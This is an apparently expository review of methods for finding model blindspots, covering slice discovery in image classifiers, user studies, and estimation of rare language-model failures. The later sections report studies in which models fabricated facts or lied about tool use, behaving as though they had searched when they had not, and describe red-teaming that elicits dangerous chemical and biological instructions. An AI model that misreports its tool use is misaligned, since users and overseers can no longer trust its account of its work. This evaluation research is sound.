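Chance alone produces some gap between the best and worst groups, and the gap tends to be larger when groups are small. If 15 groups of 223 images all had a true accuracy of 0.87, the best and worst would differ by about 8 points on average. With 20 images in each group, they would differ by about 26 points. Chance cannot explain a 31-point gap at the group sizes in this study, and 11 of the 15 groups differed significantly from the rest of the data after a Bonferroni correction. But in a search for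 groups of a few dozen images, a gap of the same size would be weak evidence of a real difference.

Part of the gap arises because the method clusters images partly by the model's prediction, so it can group images simply because the model classified them as positive. In such a group, sensitivity is close to 1 and specificity, the share of healthy cases that the model classifies as negative, is close to 0, whatever the images show. The group with the lowest accuracy fits this description, with a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.02. Its accuracy of 0.61 is essentially the share of positive predictions that were correct. The study's overall figures imply that about 58 percent of all the model's positive predictions were correct, so the model was no worse in this group than it usually is when it predicts an enlarged heart.

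To describe each group, the researchers looked for recorded attributes that were unusually common or rare in it. They associated one group with men who have a high body mass index (BMI). The model's sensitivity in this group was only 0.10, and they suggest referring such patients to a doctor instead of relying on the model. However, their analysis by recorded attributes gives a sensitivity of 0.47 for patients with a BMI above 40 and 0.48 for men, about the same as for everyone. A second run with a different embedding found a group that they associated with older patients. Sensitivity in that group was 0.17, compared with 0.45 for all patients over 60. The discovered groups probably contain a subset of these patients whom the model tended to call healthy, but nobody has identified what, if anything, distinguishes that subset.

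Seven of the 15 descriptions include the word "unknown". Two groups with similar descriptions differed by 6 points in accuracy, and two others by 24 points in sensitivity, though one of those two estimates has a margin of error of 18 points.

Many images in one group shared a more recognisable feature, a pacemaker. The model's accuracy on this group was 0.76, the second lowest. The margin of error implies that the group had roughly 200 images, so it was probably one of the smallest. Bissoto and colleagues trained a new model to reduce the highest error rate among the groups, counting this group separately. On 200 test images that other researchers had annotated for pacemakers, balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) rose from 70.0 to 73.2 percent. An improvement this small on 200 images could easily be due to chance.

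In *SEG4SEG*, Weng, Petersen and colleagues (2026) adapted discovery methods to segmentation, in which a model outlines an organ or a lesion instead of assigning a label to the whole image. They sorted the possible causes of systematic error into categories and tested the methods on four controlled types of failure and two real-world cases. The methods could identify systematic errors, but two real cases are too few to estimate how often they would succeed.

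In *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) added the radiologist's report and the technical data stored with each X-ray to Domino's image embedding. They planted their failures, as Domino's developers had in their own medical tests, and made the failing group 20 percent of every test set. In one experiment, X-rays taken from the side made up only 2 percent of the positive training cases, so the model failed on them. Precision-at-10 was 0.62 with images alone, 0.74 with all three sources and 0.91 with the technical data alone, which record the angle directly.

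That group was rare in the training data but made up about 60 of the 300 test images. With mislabelled training data, precision improved for every embedding when the failing group grew from 20 to 30 percent of the test set. The researchers attribute the weaker results at 20 percent partly to the mixture model's bias toward large clusters. In one preliminary run with failing groups of 5 percent, clustering only the misclassified images more than doubled precision for all but one embedding. This fits the results of *CB-SLICE*, which also clusters only the errors.

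### Whether a trained network discards the relevant details

In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) argue that embeddings hide some important failures. Training encourages a network to ignore differences unrelated to the diagnosis, such as how sharp or noisy a particular machine's images are. If one of these differences causes errors, the embedding may have suppressed it, in which case clustering the embedding will not reveal the group of affected images.

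They therefore work from the images themselves. A Fourier transform breaks each X-ray into patterns ranging from coarse to fine, and the method records a profile of their average strength at each level of fineness. It then groups images with similarly shaped profiles, regardless of overall brightness, by repeatedly merging the closest clusters. Clusters that end up with fewer than ten images go into a single outlier category.

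The researchers trained models on X-rays from one hospital and tested them on three other collections, for three conditions. In seven of the nine combinations, the AUC for the outliers was lower than the overall AUC, by as much as 0.21. In the other two, it was slightly higher. On X-rays from the original source, the outliers did not stand out, presumably because the models had learned to handle the variation in those X-rays.

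In one collection, the worst group for fluid around the lungs had an AUC of 0.645, while groups defined by age, sex and angle had AUCs between 0.82 and 0.86. The low AUC matches that of the pooled outliers, so this group appears to consist of leftovers from several tiny clusters. The model did badly on unusual images, but they may be unusual in different ways. Halimi and colleagues could not readily explain the differences in performance by anything visible or demographic. Without a concept that unites them, the outliers are not a blindspot as this report uses the term, and pooling them would hide any real blindspot with fewer than ten images.

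The researchers did not test their claim about embeddings directly, because they did not also cluster the same images by embedding. They did compare their outliers with those from two methods for detecting unusual inputs. The average difference in AUC was 0.103 for their method and 0.077 and 0.053 for the other two, but neither of those looks for coherent groups.

A network also cannot completely discard a detail that causes failures, since any gap in accuracy implies some separation in its own embedding. That separation may still be too small for a clustering algorithm to detect. An embedding from another network is not guaranteed to have any such separation, but the audit by Bissoto and colleagues used one, and the attributes most strongly associated with its groups were features of the acquisition, such as whether the X-ray showed the patient from the front or the side. These features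 are much more conspicuous than sharpness or noise, so the two studies may both be right about the details they examined.

### Small clusters, scattered outliers and blurred edges

The SpotCheck researchers visually inspected COCO and ImageNet embeddings from classifiers with no planted failures. For each plot, they reduced the embedding of all the training images in one class to two dimensions and coloured the points by the model's confidence in the correct class, so a blindspot should appear as a pale area. They mostly looked for blindspots that other researchers had reported. Many were visible, but the small ones had shapes that standard algorithms are likely to miss.

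Methods that separate errors from correct predictions with a few simple boundaries can miss a tiny cluster, such as the black-and-white pictures of baseball teams. A straight line can cut off a cluster at the edge of the plot, but not one in the middle. A decision tree can enclose a cluster in the middle with up to four cuts, one on each side. But each cut alone separates few errors from the many correct predictions, so the algorithm that builds the tree may not make the first one. A mixture model can fit a single bell-shaped distribution to the cluster, if the better fit outweighs the penalty for adding a distribution.

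Scattered outliers, such as the frisbees without dogs or people, are difficult for a mixture model because a cloud wide enough to cover them fits each point less well. A cloud ten times as wide in both directions as a compact one has only one-hundredth of the density at its centre, which lowers the log-likelihood by 4.6 per image. It would also include the ordinary images that lie between the outliers. The algorithm will usually get a better fit by assigning each outlier to the nearest large cluster. A method that predicts errors does not need the images to be close together, and might be able to separate out the sparse edge of the plot where they lie.

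The frisbee pictures were scattered, plausibly because they are united by the absence of dogs and people, and photographs that lack the same thing need not look alike. Images in other blindspots defined by an absence may also be scattered, although they could lie closer together in a different embedding or with more dimensions.

Some blindspots also had no sharp boundary. The model was less confident about baseball gloves when people wore them away from a baseball field. On the plot, its confidence fell gradually towards the region with these pictures and was already low just outside it, where almost all the pictures showed a field. A method that relies on confidence would include many of these pictures that don't belong, and fewer of them are enough to make a small blindspot's candidate group too mixed to recognise.

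Even a clearly visible group can be hard to describe. One pale area contained cups in sports stadiums. The model might depend on seeing a cup near a table, or the cups might be so small that shrinking the photograph for the classifier leaves only a few pixels. The correct description would be "cups in unusual places" in the first case and "very small cups" in the second, and both are broader than "cups in stadiums". The researchers did not determine which explanation was correct.

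### Asking people to describe the failures

Discovery methods leave users to describe the failures. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how well users do this for a ResNet-18 trained on COCO photographs without any planted failures. The study used five of the objects the model was trained to detect: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli.

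For each object, the researchers took the four top-ranked groups from Domino and from PlaneSpot. For comparison, they made four groups of photographs drawn at random from those in which the model had missed the object. This gave 60 groups. The 15 participants were computer science students with some background in machine learning. Each saw 12 groups without knowing which method had produced them, and three people saw each group.

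Participants saw 20 photographs from a group, with the model's errors marked. They wrote a hypothesis about where the model underperforms, such as "broccoli on pizza", and selected the photographs that matched it. They also rated how difficult the group was to describe.

The researchers then tested each of the 180 hypotheses on a sample of matching photographs. They used CLIP to rank the photographs of the object by similarity to the description, looked through the top 80, and kept up to 40 that matched. They dropped hypotheses with fewer than 15 matching photographs. As a reference, they used the 100 photographs that CLIP ranked closest to a plain description such as "a photo of broccoli". A hypothesis counted as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching photographs was at least 20 points below its accuracy on the reference.

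They repeated the check in two other ways, both using all photographs of the object as the reference. The second also changed the search to favour photographs that fit the hypothesis better than the plain description. The table gives the share of hypotheses judged correct in each check.

| Source of the group | Main check | All photographs as reference | Changed search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |
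| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |

Domino did significantly better than random errors in every version, while PlaneSpot's advantage was never statistically significant. The order of the three sources stayed the same, but the percentages depend heavily on how the researchers checked the hypotheses. The use of CLIP may also have favoured Domino, which forms its groups in CLIP's embedding and is therefore more likely to return groups that CLIP can recognise from a description. The answers were not fully independent, because each participant contributed 12 hypotheses and three people saw each group.

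In the main check, half of PlaneSpot's hypotheses and about a quarter of Domino's were wrong, although the groups looked coherent. On average, participants judged that about 13 of the 20 photographs from either method matched their description, compared with about 9 of the random errors. Yet the number of matches did not predict whether a hypothesis was correct. Among the two methods' hypotheses that matched at least 15 photographs, 60 percent were correct, compared with 61 percent overall. Johnson and colleagues attribute this to the methods selecting errors even from groups on which the model usually succeeds, as in the earlier example of zebras with people. The apparent groups of high-BMI men and older patients in the chest X-ray audit may have been misleading for the same reason.

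### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

The three participants who saw the same group often described it differently. All three agreed on only a quarter of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, and they gave three different descriptions for 30 percent of the groups. The study did not compare narrow groups with broad ones, but there are reasons to expect more trouble with narrow groups.

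A description of a narrow group has to mention more attributes, so there are more to leave out. Suppose a model recognises 80 percent of animals in general but only 20 percent of elephants with people, and people appear in a quarter of all elephant photographs. A user who notices only the elephants will write "elephants". If the model does as well as usual on the other elephant photographs, its accuracy on elephants overall is

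$$0.25 \times 20 + 0.75 \times 80 = 65 \text{ percent}.$$

The gap is then only 15 points, so the hypothesis would fail the study's check, even though the method had found a severe failure and the user had described half of it correctly. In general, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by the blindspot's share of the group that the user describes. A narrow blindspot makes up a smaller share of any broad group, so the check is more likely to miss it.

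The check doesn't catch the opposite mistake, a description that is too narrow. If the model fails on all elephants and the user writes "elephants with people", new photographs of elephants with people will confirm the failure. The user may then collect training images for only part of the problem. To find the mistake, someone would also have to test the model on elephants without people.

The study's format probably also favoured broad or common groups. If a blindspot has only eight photographs, at least 12 of the 20 on the screen show something else. The researchers asked participants to describe one concept that matched as many photographs as possible. In the example they gave participants, 15 photographs showed tennis rackets with dogs and five showed tennis rackets with people, and the correct response was to describe the ones with dogs. When a method merges a large and a small blindspot,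 a participant who follows this rule will leave out the small one. In an early pilot, participants could write freely and often described two groups at once, such as giraffes in silhouette or giraffes with a striped animal. The researchers changed the instructions because the methods are built on the assumption that each candidate corresponds to a single group.

### Finding enough images to check a hypothesis

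Johnson and colleagues could not check 44 of the 180 hypotheses because they found fewer than 15 matching photographs for each, although they had reserved three-quarters of COCO for testing. They could check about 51 of the 60 hypotheses based on random errors but only about 43 of the 60 from each discovery method, perhaps because the methods led people to write more specific descriptions. The published success rates therefore apply only to groups common enough to check and probably exclude many of the narrowest.

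Besides rarity, the choice of search affected the results. The researchers found enough photographs for 160 hypotheses with the changed search, up from 136 with the original. In a small trial on five descriptions, 75 percent of the photographs from the changed search matched, compared with 48 percent from the original. The model recognised the object in 30 percent of the matching photographs from the changed search and 47 percent of those from the original. The two searches produced different samples of the same group, so a hypothesis could pass with one and fail with the other.

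CLIP tends to rank photographs higher when they show the object clearly. The model recognised broccoli in 88 percent of the photographs closest to "a photo of broccoli" but in 58 percent of all broccoli photographs. Using a reference sample from the same kind of search partly compensates for this bias. It cannot help if the blindspot consists of photographs where the object is small or partly hidden, because the search is least likely to return those.

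With a minimum of 15 photographs, a harmless group can also look like a failure by chance. If the model's accuracy is 80 percent on both the group and the reference, this will happen about 6 percent of the time.

For a narrow group, the check may not be independent of the search, because the researchers drew the matching photographs from the same test images that the discovery methods had used. Unless they first removed the 20 photographs on display, a group with only 30 members would be tested largely on the photographs that had led to the hypothesis. Those photographs were selected for the model's errors, so its accuracy would look too low. Collecting photographs from elsewhere would avoid this problem, but it takes longer for rarer groups.

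### Why the share of missed failures is unknown

None of these studies can measure the discovery rate, the share of a model's blindspots that a method finds, because nobody knows the total number of true blindspots in an ordinary model. The 73 percent for Domino is a share of the hypotheses that people wrote and the researchers could check. A method that returned four obvious failures for each object and missed 20 narrow ones could score 100 percent on that measure.

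The candidate groups also change with the embedding. When Bissoto and colleagues replaced CLIP with BiomedCLIP, a similar network trained on biomedical images and text, the performance gaps were about as large, but four of the 15 groups were associated with lung diseases, compared with none under CLIP. Each list left out something the other included, and some failures may be missing from both.

Comparing two such lists could give a rough estimate of the total number of blindspots, much as ecologists estimate an animal population by catching animals twice. If one method finds ten confirmed blindspots and another finds eight, with four on both lists, the second method has found 40% of the first one's. If its eight are also 40% of all blindspots, the total is about 20. This assumes that the methods succeed independently and that every blindspot is equally easy to find. Narrow blindspots are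 probably hard for both methods to find, so the true total would tend to be higher than the estimate, and the missing ones would mostly be narrow.

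## Failures too rare to appear in the test set

Every method so far sorts examples that someone has already collected, so it cannot find a failure that none of them contains. Suppose a chatbot fails in 1 of 100,000 conversations. The chance that a test of 10,000 conversations includes even one of these failures is

$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^{10{,}000} \approx 9.5\%.$$

If a failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a test set needs about 300,000 conversations to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one example, by the rule of three. If it includes only one, a clustering method has no similar failures to group it with. Collecting ten examples takes about a million conversations on average.

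Failures too rare to appear in the test set still matter when enough people use a system. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If each had one conversation a week, a failure in 1 of every 100,000 conversations would happen about 12,000 times a week. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. The model would give one harmful answer a day on average, with a 63 percent chance of at least one on any given day.

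### How far a larger test reaches

The simplest response is to test on more inputs that resemble real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then counted the replies in each of 20 categories of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, the researchers applied the same grader to its real conversations and compared the rates.

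For GPT-5.4 they graded about 700,000 real conversations. The table shows six of the 20 categories, with all rates per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Previous model in use | Predicted for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
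| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The team finalized these predictions after the release but before looking at the results from real use. The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. This was 21 times as common as predicted. The simulation seems to have drawn on about 200,000 conversations, which would have contained about 70 cases at the true rate, so bad luck in sampling cannot explain the error. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, and estimate that without those differences no prediction would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

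On average, the simulation's predictions were no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. But they were closer to the actual rates in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5.

Prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before were less reliable than the simulation at showing whether a failure rate had risen or fallen. Across three releases, there were 13 comparisons in which the rate for a category covered by these prompts changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them, and the chosen prompts in seven. For example, no model failed any of the extremism prompts, although the rate of extremism failures in actual use rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

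Even a test of this size can miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues also searched the 700,000 real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They assumed that their audit would catch any kind that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds to find. These assumptions let them rule out new kinds with a rate above about 1 in 35,000. A failure that occurs in 1 of 100,000 conversations would appear seven times on average in 700,000, and would have only about a 17 percent chance of appearing at least ten times. The researchers point out that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Its chance of appearing is again 9.5 percent.

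Outside auditors have less useful data. Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. A sample of 100,000 conversations would also miss a 1-in-100,000 failure 37 percent of the time.

### Generating inputs to search for failures

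If nobody has collected an example of a failure, someone can try to make one. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, built a loop that does this for image classifiers:

1. A text-to-image model generates many pictures for a known label, such as "elephant".
2. The classifier labels the pictures.
3. A captioning model describes the ones that the classifier got wrong.
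4. The text-to-image model generates new pictures from those descriptions.
5. The classifier's error rate on the new pictures shows whether a description leads to more failures than expected.

An invented example shows why the loop can work. Suppose a classifier misses 60 percent of elephants with people and 5 percent of other elephants, and that people appear in 2 percent of the pictures the generator makes for "elephant". In a first batch of 500, about ten pictures include people. The classifier misses about six of those and 24 of the rest, so people appear in about a fifth of the captions for failures, ten times their share of the batch. The next batch is 100 pictures of "an elephant with people". The classifier misses about 60 of them, compared with about five in 100 pictures of other elephants.

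Generating pictures helps much more with rare groups than with narrowly defined ones. Once a description exists, it no longer matters how rare the group is in the collected data, because more examples take only computing time. But the number of possible descriptions grows quickly as they become more specific. With the 40 attributes from the earlier example, 100 pictures for each of the 3,120 two-attribute groups would come to 312,000 pictures. All the three-attribute groups would take 7.9 million.

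The loop also needs a first example to start from. If the generator put people beside elephants in only 1 of 100,000 pictures, a first batch of 500 would have about a 0.5 percent chance of including one. Someone would have to think of "elephants with people" and ask for it, so the search, like GH-ESD's, would be limited by its list of starting hypotheses.

Captioning can hide a failure that appeared in the first batch. If the captioning model describes the six missed pictures as "an elephant in a field", leaving out the people, the next batch will again have people in about 2 percent of the pictures, and its error rate will be about 6 percent, hardly above the usual 5. Failures are more likely to be lost this way when they depend on details that captions seldom mention, such as the position of an object or the sharpness of the image.

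The generator may be unable to draw an unusual combination. If it draws something else instead, the classifier can be marked wrong for correctly identifying what is in the picture. Generated images may also contain artifacts that confuse the classifier but never occur in photographs. Wiles and colleagues checked for this by trying the descriptions on other generators and on real images from Google Image Search, and report that the failures carried over. *GHOST* (2025), which generates images that cause multimodal models to report things that are not there, describes an earlier system, DASH, that also ends by retrieving real images similar to its generated ones. Such checks are hardest for the rarest groups, because there may be few real images to retrieve.

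*DILLEMA* (2025) stays closer to the collected data. It captions an existing image, has a language model choose something to change and rewrite the caption, and then generates a new image that keeps the layout and critical elements of the original. For example, a daytime street scene could become the same street at night, and the original label should still apply because the important objects stay in place. Crowd workers judged the images valid and realistic, with high agreement. But the search starts from scenes already in the collection, so it is best suited to failures one edit away from them.

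A search can also adapt without generating images. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022) describes AdaVision, which suggests topics and retrieves existing images for a person to check, using the failures found so far to choose what to retrieve next. Across 100 retrievals in each of 12 topics, it found significantly more failures than a search that did not adapt. Most of the gain came after the first few failures were found, so AdaVision helps most with groups the user has already started to uncover. It can only retrieve images that are already in the collection it searches.

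### Estimating the probability of a rare output

One can also estimate how likely a failure is without finding a description of it. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this problem in a setting small enough to check the answers. They used three language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight fixed input distributions, each of which produced strings of independently drawn tokens (words or pieces of words). The rare event was that a particular token was the model's top prediction for the next token. They measured the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution, then chose tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

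One family of methods uses importance sampling. It draws inputs from a different distribution $q$, in which the failure is more common, and then corrects for the change. If $p$ is the original distribution and $F(x)$ is 1 when the model fails on input $x$ and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $n$ draws is

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,F(x_i).$$

Suppose a model fails whenever a certain phrase appears, which happens in 1 in 100,000 inputs. An auditor changes the sampling distribution so that half of the inputs contain the phrase, leaves it otherwise unchanged, and draws 1,000 inputs. About 500 will be failures. To correct for the oversampling, the auditor gives each failure a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. The estimated failure rate is then 500 × 0.00002/1,000, which is the correct 1 in 100,000, with a standard error of about 3 percent of its value. Ordinary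 sampling would need about 100 million inputs to be as precise.

The estimate is right on average for any $q$ that can produce every failing input, but it can still be too low in nearly every audit. Suppose a second, equally rare phrase also causes failures and the auditor does not know about it. The chance that it appears anywhere in the 1,000 draws is only about 0.5 percent. The estimate would therefore almost always be near 1 in 100,000, when the true rate is 2 in 100,000, and its standard error would be small even though it missed half the failures.

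Wu and Hilton find a suitable $q$ automatically, using how the model's output responds to changes in its input. One version changes the frequency of each token separately. Another changes whole inputs one token at a time, so it can focus on particular combinations of tokens. The first version did better on the smaller models, and the second did better on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models are more likely to respond to interactions between tokens. This difference matters for narrow blindspots because a failure on "elephants with people" may depend on both words appearing together.

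The alternative is to extrapolate from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, without finding any failing input. Wu and Hilton's main method splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts, treats the parts as independent, and recombines them across inputs. Suppose a failure requires two internal signals, one in each part, and each signal occurs in 1 of 1,000 inputs. A sample of 10,000 inputs would contain about ten with each signal but probably none with both. Combining every first part with every second part gives 100 million artificial activations, of which about 100 have both signals. The resulting estimate of 1 in a million is correct if the signals are independent. But the method would give the same estimate if the signals never occurred together, when the true probability would be zero.

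In Wu and Hilton's tests, both versions of importance sampling were more accurate than this extrapolation, which was more accurate than a simple bell-curve fit. But many of the raw estimates were zero, where the error measure is undefined. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known probabilities, which an auditor with a real model would not have.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, ran the same benchmark with a measure of error that allows estimates of zero, so no adjustment was necessary. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often failed to find a single input that produced the token, and so gave an estimate of zero. Extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu's own method was usually more accurate when the measure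 penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, but extrapolation did better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily, because its errors tended to be overestimates.

### Reaching a failure in stages

Parulekar and Liu's method is a form of multilevel splitting, which breaks one very unlikely event into a chain of less unlikely ones. An auditor scores 100 random inputs by how close the model comes to failing, keeps the top ten, and makes small random changes to them to build a new set of 100 that all score at least as high as the lowest of the ten. After four rounds, suppose that ten of the current 100 inputs cause an actual failure. The estimate is

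$$0.1^4 \times \frac{10}{100} = 0.00001,$$

from fewer than 500 evaluations in total. It is a rough estimate, since each factor rests on only 100 related inputs, but ordinary sampling of the same size would almost certainly have shown no failures.

Parulekar and Liu apply the idea to activations rather than text, so their chain ends in artificial activations that may match no real input. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) apply it to prompts and need only the model's replies. They used their method, RareTrap, to look for overlong or repetitive replies. It produced estimates from as few as 200 evaluations for 10 open-weight models and, for overlong replies only, for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

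RareTrap generates its prompts by drawing random numbers and using another language model to convert them into tokens. The prompts were not written by people, and the estimated probabilities varied substantially depending on which model did the conversion. Eshra and colleagues say that the results are for comparing models under the same conditions and do not estimate how often a failure occurs in use.

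Splitting also requires a score that rises before the failure happens. Reply length works as such a score, because a reply of 2,000 words is partway to one of 20,000. If a classifier is fully confident in its answer for every picture of an elephant until a person appears in one, the search has no rising score to follow.

### Forecasting from the worst queries

A chatbot can answer the same query differently each time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. A query that looks safe after one reply may have an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000, so a small test can contain useful information about failures even if none occur.

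Their forecast uses only the upper tail of these probabilities. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that 1 in $n$ queries exceeds, which is roughly the highest that an auditor can expect among $n$ queries. The method converts each elicitation probability $p$ to a score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for large $n$ the scores $\psi_n$ of these worst queries often follow a straight line,

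$$\ln \frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b,$$

with $a$ negative. Solving for the probability gives

$$-\ln Q(n) = e^{b/a}\, n^{1/a}.$$

Each tenfold increase in queries therefore shrinks the left side by the same factor. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, 1 in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.0001 (10⁻⁴), and the highest probability is about 0.001 (10⁻³). Going from 1 in 100 queries to 1 in 1,000 therefore multiplies the exponent by about 0.75. The forecast multiplies it by 0.75 again for each further tenfold increase in the number of queries.

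| Number of queries | Exponent | Highest elicitation probability | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.0001 | measured |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.001 | measured |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.006 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 0.02 | forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested this on queries written by a language model to extract instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Seventy-two percent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that figure and the 1.7 average describe the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Their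 method underestimated the probability 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the simpler one.

Forecasts were better for the number of queries that would exceed a set elicitation probability when fewer than expected, or none, had done so in the test. These were off by a factor of six or seven on average. Forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful output in a deployment of up to 500,000 queries were off by an average factor of about 20 when based on a test of 1,000. In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which can be read directly from the model's output probabilities. A smaller experiment sampled whole replies and found similar patterns in many cases.

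The experiments covered at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion would take six. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend further, but checking this would require generating the billion queries. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same distribution, and they note that a test set may be too small to capture how the tail behaves.

That last limitation is serious for blindspots. In the worked example, suppose that 1 in 50,000 queries belongs to a separate group on which the model always fails. A test of 1,000 queries would contain none of them 98 percent of the time, and the forecast for 100,000 queries would then still be 0.02. But 100,000 queries would include at least one member of the group 86 percent of the time, which would make the highest elicitation probability 1. The forecast works if the worst queries in use are more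 extreme versions of the worst queries in the test, but a blindspot can consist of a different kind of query.

### How often a failure occurs and which inputs share it

A model with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 may fail every time on a kind of input that makes up 1 in 100,000 inputs, or it may fail at random on 1 in 100,000 replies whatever the input. Either would cause about 12,000 failures a week in the earlier example, but there is a blindspot to find only in the first case, because those failures share a kind of input.

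Repeating a query helps tell these cases apart. Angell and colleagues gave five language models 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B always produced its most likely next word, it answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, 74.0 percent of the requests received at least one harmful reply. For many of these requests, then, failure depends partly on chance. Wording also matters, since ordinary rephrasing could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

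Sampling 10,000 replies per query takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues also use importance sampling, with a version of the model that they deliberately made less safe. This matches the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies are enough to estimate a failure probability of around 1 in 10,000. At that probability, plain sampling with 500 replies would produce even one failure only about 5 percent of the time. The method estimates the probability for one known query, which could be used in a forecast like that of Jones and colleagues, but it does not identify other queries with the same risk.

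A method can estimate the risk of failure without identifying the subgroup where failures occur. Wu and Hilton's extrapolation returns only a probability, not the inputs that fail. They regard this as a strength because the method could work even where finding a failing input is practically impossible. Importance sampling does produce failing inputs, but someone would still have to work out what they have in common. The categories in the OpenAI study describe what the model did, such as fabricating a fact, but not which conversations lead to it.

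Generated images can show that a classifier misses 60 percent of elephants with people, but not how often users will submit such pictures. To get the overall rate of this failure, an auditor has to multiply the error rate by the group's share of real inputs. If 1 in 50,000 photographs in use shows elephants with people, the failure occurs in about 1.2 of every 100,000 photographs.

Measuring that share takes many real photographs, though they do not need labels in advance. A million photographs would include about 20 that show both elephants and people. An automatic tagger that found all 20 and wrongly tagged 1 in 1,000 of the others would return about 1,020 photographs, which a person could check in a few hours. The count of 20 would still have a margin of error of about nine.
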